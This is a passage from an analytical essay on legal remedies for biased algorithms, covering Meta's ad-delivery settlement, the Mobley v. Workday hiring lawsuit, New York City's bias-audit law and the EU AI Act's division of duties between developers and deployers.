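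Austin (2023), Meta's civil rights chief, made the company's case in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. The system brings the audience that sees an advert closer to the one the advertiser chose, using group totals so that nobody receives a record of an individual's race. Experts still disagree about what fairness in advertising means, but Austin argued that the company could not wait for a consensus when housing, jobs and credit were at stake. That is a fair point, because a flawed target that a company must meet often achieves more than a perfect one that nobody has agreed on, as the weaker results for job and credit adverts suggest.

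How far the system succeeds depends on what the wrong was. If Meta's wrong was steering housing adverts by sex and race, the system remedies it by reducing the steering, even when nobody sees more adverts. If the wrong was that some people never heard about homes they could have rented, a remedy should also show the adverts to more of those people. The Justice Department's complaint concerned the steering, and the target followed from it. But the purpose of stopping discrimination in housing is surely to give people access to homes, and the parties could have protected that access by also setting a condition on the number of people reached.

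The division of power was simpler here than with the British police software. Meta built and ran the delivery system and set the bids, so no advertiser could have fixed the bias. Yet advertisers bear the higher cost, and neither they nor the people missing from their audiences helped set the target.

### After 27 June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. It presumably did, since there appears to be no public record of an extension or of an earlier end, which would have required the court's approval. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced the expiry. It is not publicly known whether the system still runs. Meta's descriptions of it were still online in the summer of 2026, but they date from 2023, so they are not evidence that it is still operating.

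Public reporting stopped long before the settlement's end date. The Justice Department's case page lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the last covering May to August 2024, but the schedule called for five more. Those may exist, because the settlement required Meta and Guidehouse to send reports to the government but did not require them to publish the reports. In December 2023 Meta promised to post the reports on its own site "on an ongoing basis", but in July 2026 the page with that promise had not been updated since.

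The order to run the system and the court's power to enforce it both expired with the settlement. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The government gave up its claims about conduct before the settlement and promised not to bring a related case while the settlement was in force, but it could now sue over later conduct. Such a case looks unlikely for now because federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact.

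If Meta weakened the system or switched it off, advertisers would see at most a change in their costs and audiences. An outsider could still detect the change by repeating the paired test, which needs no access to Meta's data. The budgets for the original 36 pairs totalled $1,440.

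## Workday and hiring software: whether the vendor or the employer answers

Meta settled its case, so no court decided whether the company was legally responsible for how it delivered adverts. A court may decide that question for a vendor in a lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A Workday witness testified that its recruiting product handled over 356 million job applications in 2024, Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Derek Mobley, who had applied to more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, sued the company in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

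The bias in Workday's software is only alleged, whereas in the earlier cases a test had established the bias before people argued about the repair. Workday has tested at least one of its tools, but a court has let it keep the results secret, so the public cannot tell whether the company knows of a bias.

### Mobley's allegations and Workday's answer

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his account. Every employer turned him down, including Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing a similar job as a contractor. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that nobody had read it. His CV named Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and gave his graduation year as 1995, so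 software could infer his race and approximate age. He also says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on the Workday-branded personality tests that some employers required.

The case now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

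Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. It also said the software compares only qualifications and is not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That last point answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact. The American health risk score did not use race either, but it still ranked Black patients too low.

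Workday's point about control is stronger. The rating harms nobody if recruiters ignore it and read every application, but if they open only the applications rated "strong", the software has in practice rejected everyone else.

### How a vendor can count as an employer

Federal employment discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. The reasoning has five steps:

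1. The federal laws on discrimination by race and sex (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company is an agent in this sense if an employer has delegated to it something employers traditionally do themselves, such as hiring. Another court had applied this rule to a benefits administrator whose calculations gave men higher pensions than women.
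3. Rejecting applicants and choosing who advances are traditional functions of an employer.
4. The law looks at which function the employer delegated, so it makes no difference whether a person or a program performs it.
5. Mobley plausibly alleged such a delegation. He pointed to the rejections sent at night and to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

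Lin also limited the theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not an agent, because its program takes no part in choosing. The distinction is between software that applies the employer's rule and software that contributes the vendor's judgement. One product can do both, since a recruiter might use it to hide all applicants without a degree, which applies the employer's rule, or to sort applicants by match rating, which relies on the vendor's judgement.

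The best argument for the theory came from a hypothetical that Lin put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers that buy it don't know. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without liability for agents, it seems nobody would be liable.

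Mobley lost on two other points. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because an agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but under appeals court precedent awareness is not intent. A vendor that measures a disparity and leaves its tool unchanged has therefore not committed disparate treatment under federal law on that ground alone. The main federal claim against it is disparate impact, which does not require intent.

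### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which others can choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, did not recommend hiring, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

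Workday objected that its software never recommends anyone, so nobody could qualify to join the case. Lin replied that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation. Workday also warned that hundreds of millions of people might qualify, since its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". At this stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, and the order only required that people be told about the case. More than 15,000 people have joined.

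The order treats having to compete on unequal terms as the injury. An applicant who wants the court to stop the practice therefore does not have to prove that they would have got the job, or even that they were qualified. Their qualifications could matter if they want damages, so a court order to change the software may be easier to win than compensation for the people it rejected.

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to claim disparate impact. Workday could cite decisions by two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country, so the argument is stronger than Bussing suggests in calling it "sketchy" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. *Workday* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company was still seeking an early appeal on the question in July. If Workday won that appeal, the 15,000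 would lose the federal claim that brought them together.

The March order also dismissed some claims under California law and a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, but let the plaintiffs revise them. Hughes then alleged that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the revised claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California's employment discrimination law can protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

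Under that law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. Mobley's earlier claim that Workday aided and abetted its customers' discrimination failed partly because he had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated, a problem the plaintiffs can now avoid. Lin also struck out a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

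### Who may see the evidence

To establish disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Plausible allegations were enough to start the case, but to win, the plaintiffs need to know how the software rated applicants from different groups. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over either of the two most obvious sources of that information.

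Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests. The plaintiffs had argued that the data were underlying facts and that Workday's lawyers had been giving business advice, according to HaystackID's *AI Governance*. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data for the purpose of legal advice and that it had not given the data to a regulator. A public "AI Fact Sheet" that mentioned bias testing did not waive the privilege, because it revealed only that the tests existed.

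A reasonable argument for protecting such tests is that a company may not test at all if it expects the results to become evidence against it. But the protection also discourages repair. Workday said it gave access to the tests only to people who needed them for legal advice. If a company follows that rule strictly, the engineers who could fix a biased tool never see the results. Sharing the results with them to improve the product means the tests begin to serve a business purpose, which weakens the claim to privilege. Maatman and colleagues, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, nevertheless advise companies to conduct bias tests under the direction of lawyers.

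Workday may have other tests that its engineers do see. It told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", but outsiders cannot check this. To use the privileged results in its defence, Workday would probably have to disclose them, because a party generally cannot rely on privileged material while withholding it.

The other source was data about the applicants. Workday stores this data, but its standard contract says the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in it, as CDF Labor Law (2026) reports. The contract allows Workday to release data under a court order. Beeler held that this did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

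Like a hospital with a risk score, an employer could compare its own applicants' ratings by group. But it has a reason not to, because the results could support a claim against it. Applicants usually can't make this comparison because they see only a rejection.

Beeler ordered Workday to produce documents it had prepared for the government about its own workforce. The documents are relevant because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, and they may show whether the company knew of possible disparities. But documents about one company's workforce are weak evidence about applicants to thousands of other companies.

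### What the plaintiffs have and have not shown

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class, unlike a collective, can include people who have not signed up. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data the plaintiffs had obtained, and declined to give an opinion on causation. These gaps are serious. They exist partly because the data was hard to get, though the court had also noted that the plaintiffs' lawyers apparently left whole volumes of documents unread for months.

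Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. One might expect a difference if the features had caused the rejections. But most applicants are rejected or hear nothing anyway. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers made about 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or one for every 13 applications. A modest bias would be hard to detect among so many rejections without comparing rates.

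The same problem weakens the inference from Mobley's own record. An applicant with a 1 in 13 chance of success at each job would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing 100 times in a row. If his chance of success were 3%, perhaps because he applied for more competitive jobs, the chance of 100 straight failures would be about 1 in 20. His record justifies an investigation, but it can't show that the software was the cause. Better evidence would be how often the tools gave high ratings to similarly qualified people in each group, and how much those ratings affected who got an interview.

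### When every component passes its own test

Part of Workday's argument against a single class is that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to use and how to configure them. The law firm Seyfarth similarly complains in its review *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the court mostly referred to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. Combining parts in this way also means that a hiring process can be biased even when every supplier's test finds nothing wrong.

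Suppose an employer buys one tool that checks skills and another that checks experience, from different suppliers, and interviews only applicants who pass both. Each group has 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the skills tool | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Pass the experience tool | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Pass both and get an interview | 400 | 250 | 0.625 |

Each supplier can truthfully report that its tool selects both groups at the same rate, but the combined process has an impact ratio of 0.625, well below the four-fifths guideline. In Group A, the people who pass one tool mostly pass the other. Fewer people in Group B pass both, because that group includes more career changers, who have recent training but little experience, and more long-serving workers whose skills are out of date.

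Small disparities can also accumulate. If one tool has an impact ratio of 0.85, and a second has the same ratio among the people who passed the first, both ratios are above four fifths but the combined ratio is about 0.72.

In the example, the employer made the rule that applicants must pass both tools, and only the employer sees the combined result. The employer could let a strong result on one tool offset a weak result on the other. If a single vendor sold the tools as a package with that rule as the default, the vendor would have a much larger part in the decision and could fix the problem for all its customers. Either way, someone has to test the whole process on real applicants.

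### What a contract can shift

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. It can change whether the vendor or the employer ends up paying, but it does not stop an applicant from suing either one.

Suppose a court orders an employer to pay $5 million because of a biased tool. If the vendor has promised to indemnify the employer only up to one year's fees of $400,000, the employer bears the other $4.6 million. Conversely, if the employer has promised to cover claims that arise from its choice of settings, a vendor held liable as the employer's agent may recover the money from the employer.

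The contract is especially important because an employer would be unwise to rely on Title VII to make a vendor share the cost of liability. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII had no federal right to recover part of that cost from a union that shared responsibility.

These terms affect repair as well as cost. A vendor that risks paying only $400,000 has less reason to retrain a model than one that risks $5 million. An employer that bears most of the risk can usually do little more than switch the feature off. It would make more sense for vendors to pay for faults in their models and employers to pay for faults in their own settings and rules.

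Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. This protects applicants' privacy but makes it harder for Workday to find bias that appears only in use. A contract could instead require the employer to send the vendor totals by group, without names.

After the 2025 order, the law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers to audit their vendors. A vendor with privileged test results has a reason to refuse, because showing them to a customer could waive the privilege. If the vendor refuses, the employer would have to test the tool itself or buy another one.

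### The federal retreat and the claims that remain

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024. It later deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a lower priority (Executive Order 14281).

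According to the order, disparate impact liability presumes discrimination from unequal outcomes alone, and so pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The concern has some basis, since some repairs risk disparate treatment. But employers can keep a practice they can justify, and a vendor can often reduce an unjustified gap by changing the tool for everyone. Knowing about a bias is not the same as intending it, so an agency that pursues only intentional discrimination will not act on most known biases in software.

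The order changed what agencies do but did not amend the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue. But they lose the help of the EEOC, which can investigate employers and demand their records. Mobley and the other plaintiffs have spent years trying to get such records themselves.

Some states have moved in the other direction, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. In Connecticut, since October 2026, employers cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but it does not have to. To benefit, an employer would have to disclose its results,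 so the law encourages the openness that the ruling on privilege discourages. Colorado has a statute on automated decisions, and New York City requires audits of hiring tools.

The remaining claims against Workday allege disparate impact based on race, sex, age and disability under federal law, and discrimination based on race, sex and age under California law. The plaintiffs can ask to restore the claims of intentional discrimination if they find evidence of intent.

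Mills describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, as a claim under consumer reporting law that another vendor, Eightfold, profiles and scores job applicants without adequate disclosure. The plaintiffs can win such a case without proving a disparity between groups. If the case led vendors to tell applicants about their scores, applicants could at least find out whether software had rated them. Workday says most members of Mobley's collective cannot show that they were rated.

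## New York City's hiring audits: published figures without a pass mark

Workday persuaded a court to let it keep its bias tests secret. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a bias audit every year. But New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets no level that the results must reach, and it does not require an employer whose audit shows a large disparity to repair the tool or stop using it. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

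### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interprets that condition narrowly. The condition is met only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Software that only looks for people who haven't applied is exempt.

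Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and 30% each to a recruiter's opinion and a work sample. The law covers the tool. If another employer gives the same score and the recruiter's opinion 40% each, the law doesn't apply, although the score has the same weight in both cases.

An employer with a covered tool has three duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
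- The employer must publish a summary on its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least 10 business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but this law doesn't oblige the employer to provide one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law puts no duties on the vendor, even though the vendor may be the only party that can retrain the tool. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in the Workday case.

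According to guidance for employers from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, handles complaints under the city's own discrimination law. The public can report missing audits, summaries and notices through DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

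### How auditors calculate the ratio

If a tool selects 50% of the applicants in Group A and 30% of those in Group B, Group B's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The group with the highest selection rate always has a ratio of 1.

Many tools score applicants, and the employer decides who advances. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample and compares the shares. This comparison can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and half of each group score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 140 of them are from Group A and 60 from Group B, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

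Auditors have not applied even the basic formula consistently. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

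### What a ratio of 0.8 can and cannot show

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but the employer may still be able to justify the practice. Employers can also be sued over practices with higher ratios.

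One reason is that the ratio does not account for sample size. If a tool selects 5 of 10 people in Group A and 3 of 10 in Group B, the ratio is 0.6. But a gap of at least two people would appear about half the time even if everyone had the same 40% chance of selection. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the rule. Yet chance could not plausibly explain that gap, and 800 fewer people in Group B advance.

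Small groups cause a further problem because every group is compared with the most successful one. DCWP's rule includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The audit covers 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, none with more than 20 people. Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. A tool with no bias could easily produce that figure. If 14 groups of 12 people all had a 50% chance of a high score, the luckiest group would typically have nine high scorers and the unluckiest three, which also gives a ratio of 0.33.

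The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it also means the audits often give no ratio for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

### Pooled data and missing data

Auditors can get larger samples by pooling data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In a hypothetical example, ten employers of equal size pool their data, and only one has a disparity.

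| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Nine other employers together | 4,500 of 9,000 | 4,500 of 9,000 | 1.0 |
| All ten | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 |

All ten employers can publish the ratio of 0.96, including the one where Group B does much worse. Pooling can also create a disparity that no single employer has if one group applies mainly to the more selective firms. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue had some identical results, probably because they drew on the same analysis.

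An employer without enough data may use test data instead, and DCWP sets no requirements for the quality of that data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people.

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. DCWP doesn't let auditors infer it, whereas Meta estimated users' race from surnames and ZIP codes. Suppose a tool selects 50% of Group A and 45% of Group B (450 of the 1,000 applicants known to belong to it), so the ratio of Group B's selection rate to Group A's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants gave no information. If they all belonged to Group B and the tool rejected them all, Group B's selection rate would fall to 37.5% (450 of 1,200) and the ratio to 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08.

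Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in a random sample of 391, drawn mostly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything missed.

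| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer may have no audit on its website because it uses no such software, because it has decided that its software is exempt, or because it is hiding a bad result. It may also have put the audit somewhere hard to find. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent directly to applicants.

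Published results are probably better than typical ones. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, without explaining why.

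Gerchick and colleagues counted audits rather than individual ratios, and found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if just 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all full audits would include one. Counting audits with any low ratio therefore makes the tools look worse than counting individual ratios does. Neither count shows how many of the low ratios reflect a real disparity.

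An employer with a bad result may have a financial reason to hide it. The maximum penalty for a year of daily violations is $547,500, according to Wright and colleagues, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 would give rejected applicants the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in the Workday case have struggled to obtain.

### Enforcement before and after 2026

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know whether software has scored them or whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*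 (2026). Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these hiring audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some related to auditors' independence and the data they used. The comparison shows that DCWP's checks were lax. It doesn't show how many employers failed to publish an audit, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published one. The potential violations concern the law's requirements for audits, so they are little evidence of how many of the tools were biased.

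The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

DCWP then got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By November 2026 the city had increased the department's budget and staff, and automated decisions were one of Levine's early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,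 NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but it would not by itself lead to repairs. DCWP can order an employer to comply with Local Law 144, but an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure and notifies candidates.

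### Whether any employer changed a tool

No employer or vendor appears to have said publicly that it changed a tool because of a published ratio. The audits couldn't reliably reveal such a change either. Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in only 13 cases. The reports often didn't identify the version of the tool, and some appeared to use data from the same period in both years. If a ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the vendor might have repaired the tool, or the auditor might have used different data.

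There is better evidence that some employers stopped using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same, although the city had not yet taken action against anyone. As in Amsterdam, the people who replace the software may also be biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to test them.

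Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. That may well have led to unannounced repairs.

### Should the law have a pass mark?

There are good reasons to publish ratios without requiring a minimum. A minimum of 0.8 could work like a quota, because the quickest way for an employer to reach it may be to give the less successful group an easier cut-off, which risks disparate treatment. An employer could also raise Group B's ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by cutting Group A's selection rate from 50% to 37.5%, without advancing any more people from Group B. When groups are small, many unbiased tools would fail by chance. Disclosure avoids these problems and lets applicants, researchers and regulators judge each figure in context.

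Applicants can do very little with the figures. The Cornell students often failed to find an audit, even after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood the ratio would still have no comparable figure for human recruiters, and the law gives applicants no right to have a person review their application instead.

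Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even if it is arbitrary and blunt. Objections about quotas and small samples are much weaker if missing the minimum leads to an inquiry instead of a ban. The city could require an employer to act when a ratio is below 0.8 and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The employer would have to explain the gap, test whether another cut-off or tool would reduce it, and publish its decision. It could keep the tool if it could justify doing so.

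Such a rule would give employers another reason to hide bad results, unless fines for withholding an audit rose or publishing one became less risky. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered legal protection to employers that publish. Protection would encourage honesty but could deprive rejected applicants of a claim. A reasonable compromise would be to protect an employer only for a short period after the audit, and only if it used that time to repair the tool.

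## European and Colorado law: dividing the duty between developer and deployer

New York City requires employers to publish disparities in their hiring software but doesn't require anyone to fix them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 would require fixes. For systems it classes as "high-risk", which include hiring tools, the developer must correct a faulty system, and the deployer must stop using one that endangers people's rights. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that also divided responsibility between developers and deployers, but repealed it before it took effect.

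### One biased tool, from sale to recall

The European Commission publishes each article of the Act on its own page, and four of them cover the chain of duties: *Article 10* on data, *Article 20* on correction, *Article 25* on who becomes responsible after a change, and *Article 26* on deployers.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor trains a hiring tool on past decisions by shops in small towns, where few applicants went to school abroad. The tool learns to give foreign school certificates low scores. A retailer buys it to shortlist applicants in a large city. A year later, the retailer compares the results by ethnic group.

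| | Majority shortlisted | Minority shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test before sale | 450 of 900 (50%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | 0.92 |
| Retailer's first year | 1,500 of 3,000 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 0.70 |

Before the sale, Article 10 requires the vendor to examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also take account of the place and the people the tool is for. A vendor that sells a tool for use in cities but trains it on data from small towns has probably broken this rule. The vendor must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure. This could reveal a fault like the one in the American health risk score, even if the tool used no protected traits. But because Article 10 regulates data sets, a vendor can comply without achieving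 equal shortlisting rates.

After the sale, Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor the tool on the basis of the vendor's instructions. If those instructions don't mention comparing ethnic groups, the retailer may still do so, but the article doesn't separately require it. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), recognises that deployers' actions can also cause bias and lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct it. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this permission doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

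The conditions on this permission protect privacy but make the bias harder to fix. The retailer can't let anyone else see the sensitive records, so it can tell the vendor that the rates are 50% and 35%, but not which applicants belong to which group. It must also delete the records once it has corrected the bias, so it can't run the old applications through the vendor's next version to see whether the bias has returned.

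Once the retailer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger applicants' fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination, it also appears to be a "serious incident", because that term includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The retailer would then have to report it immediately. Because the report would come close to admitting that the retailer had itself broken discrimination law, the retailer has a motive to decide that the gap is lawful.

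Under Article 20, the vendor must work with the retailer to investigate the causes of such a risk. If the vendor has reason to think the tool breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the tool out of service at companies that already have it. The vendor must also inform its other customers, so they would hear about a fault that only one customer had measured.

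Under Article 82 of the Act, the authority can order measures against a system that complies but still endangers fundamental rights. The vendor could therefore have to correct the tool even if it examined its data properly and took appropriate measures. A large company that breaks its duties under the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### When a repair changes who is responsible

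Suppose the vendor is slow, and the retailer decides to repair the tool itself by retraining it on city applicants. Article 25 makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, with all the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its compliance assessment, and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. The definition doesn't exempt changes that make the system fairer. A cautious retailer may therefore prefer to switch the tool off or wait for the vendor.

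*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses several similar cases. In one, a retailer regularly retrains a hiring tool on the last 12 months of applications. In another, the retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's settings page. Either change could alter how the tool treats different groups, and Schnurr regards both as ambiguous. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

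A vendor can prevent some of this uncertainty by planning for repairs in its first assessment. It might assess the tool at every cut-off from 50 to 70 and let customers choose within that range. A retailer that stayed within the range would not become the provider. As Schnurr points out, the vendor decides how broad to make the assessment, and so how much reassessment it leaves to others.

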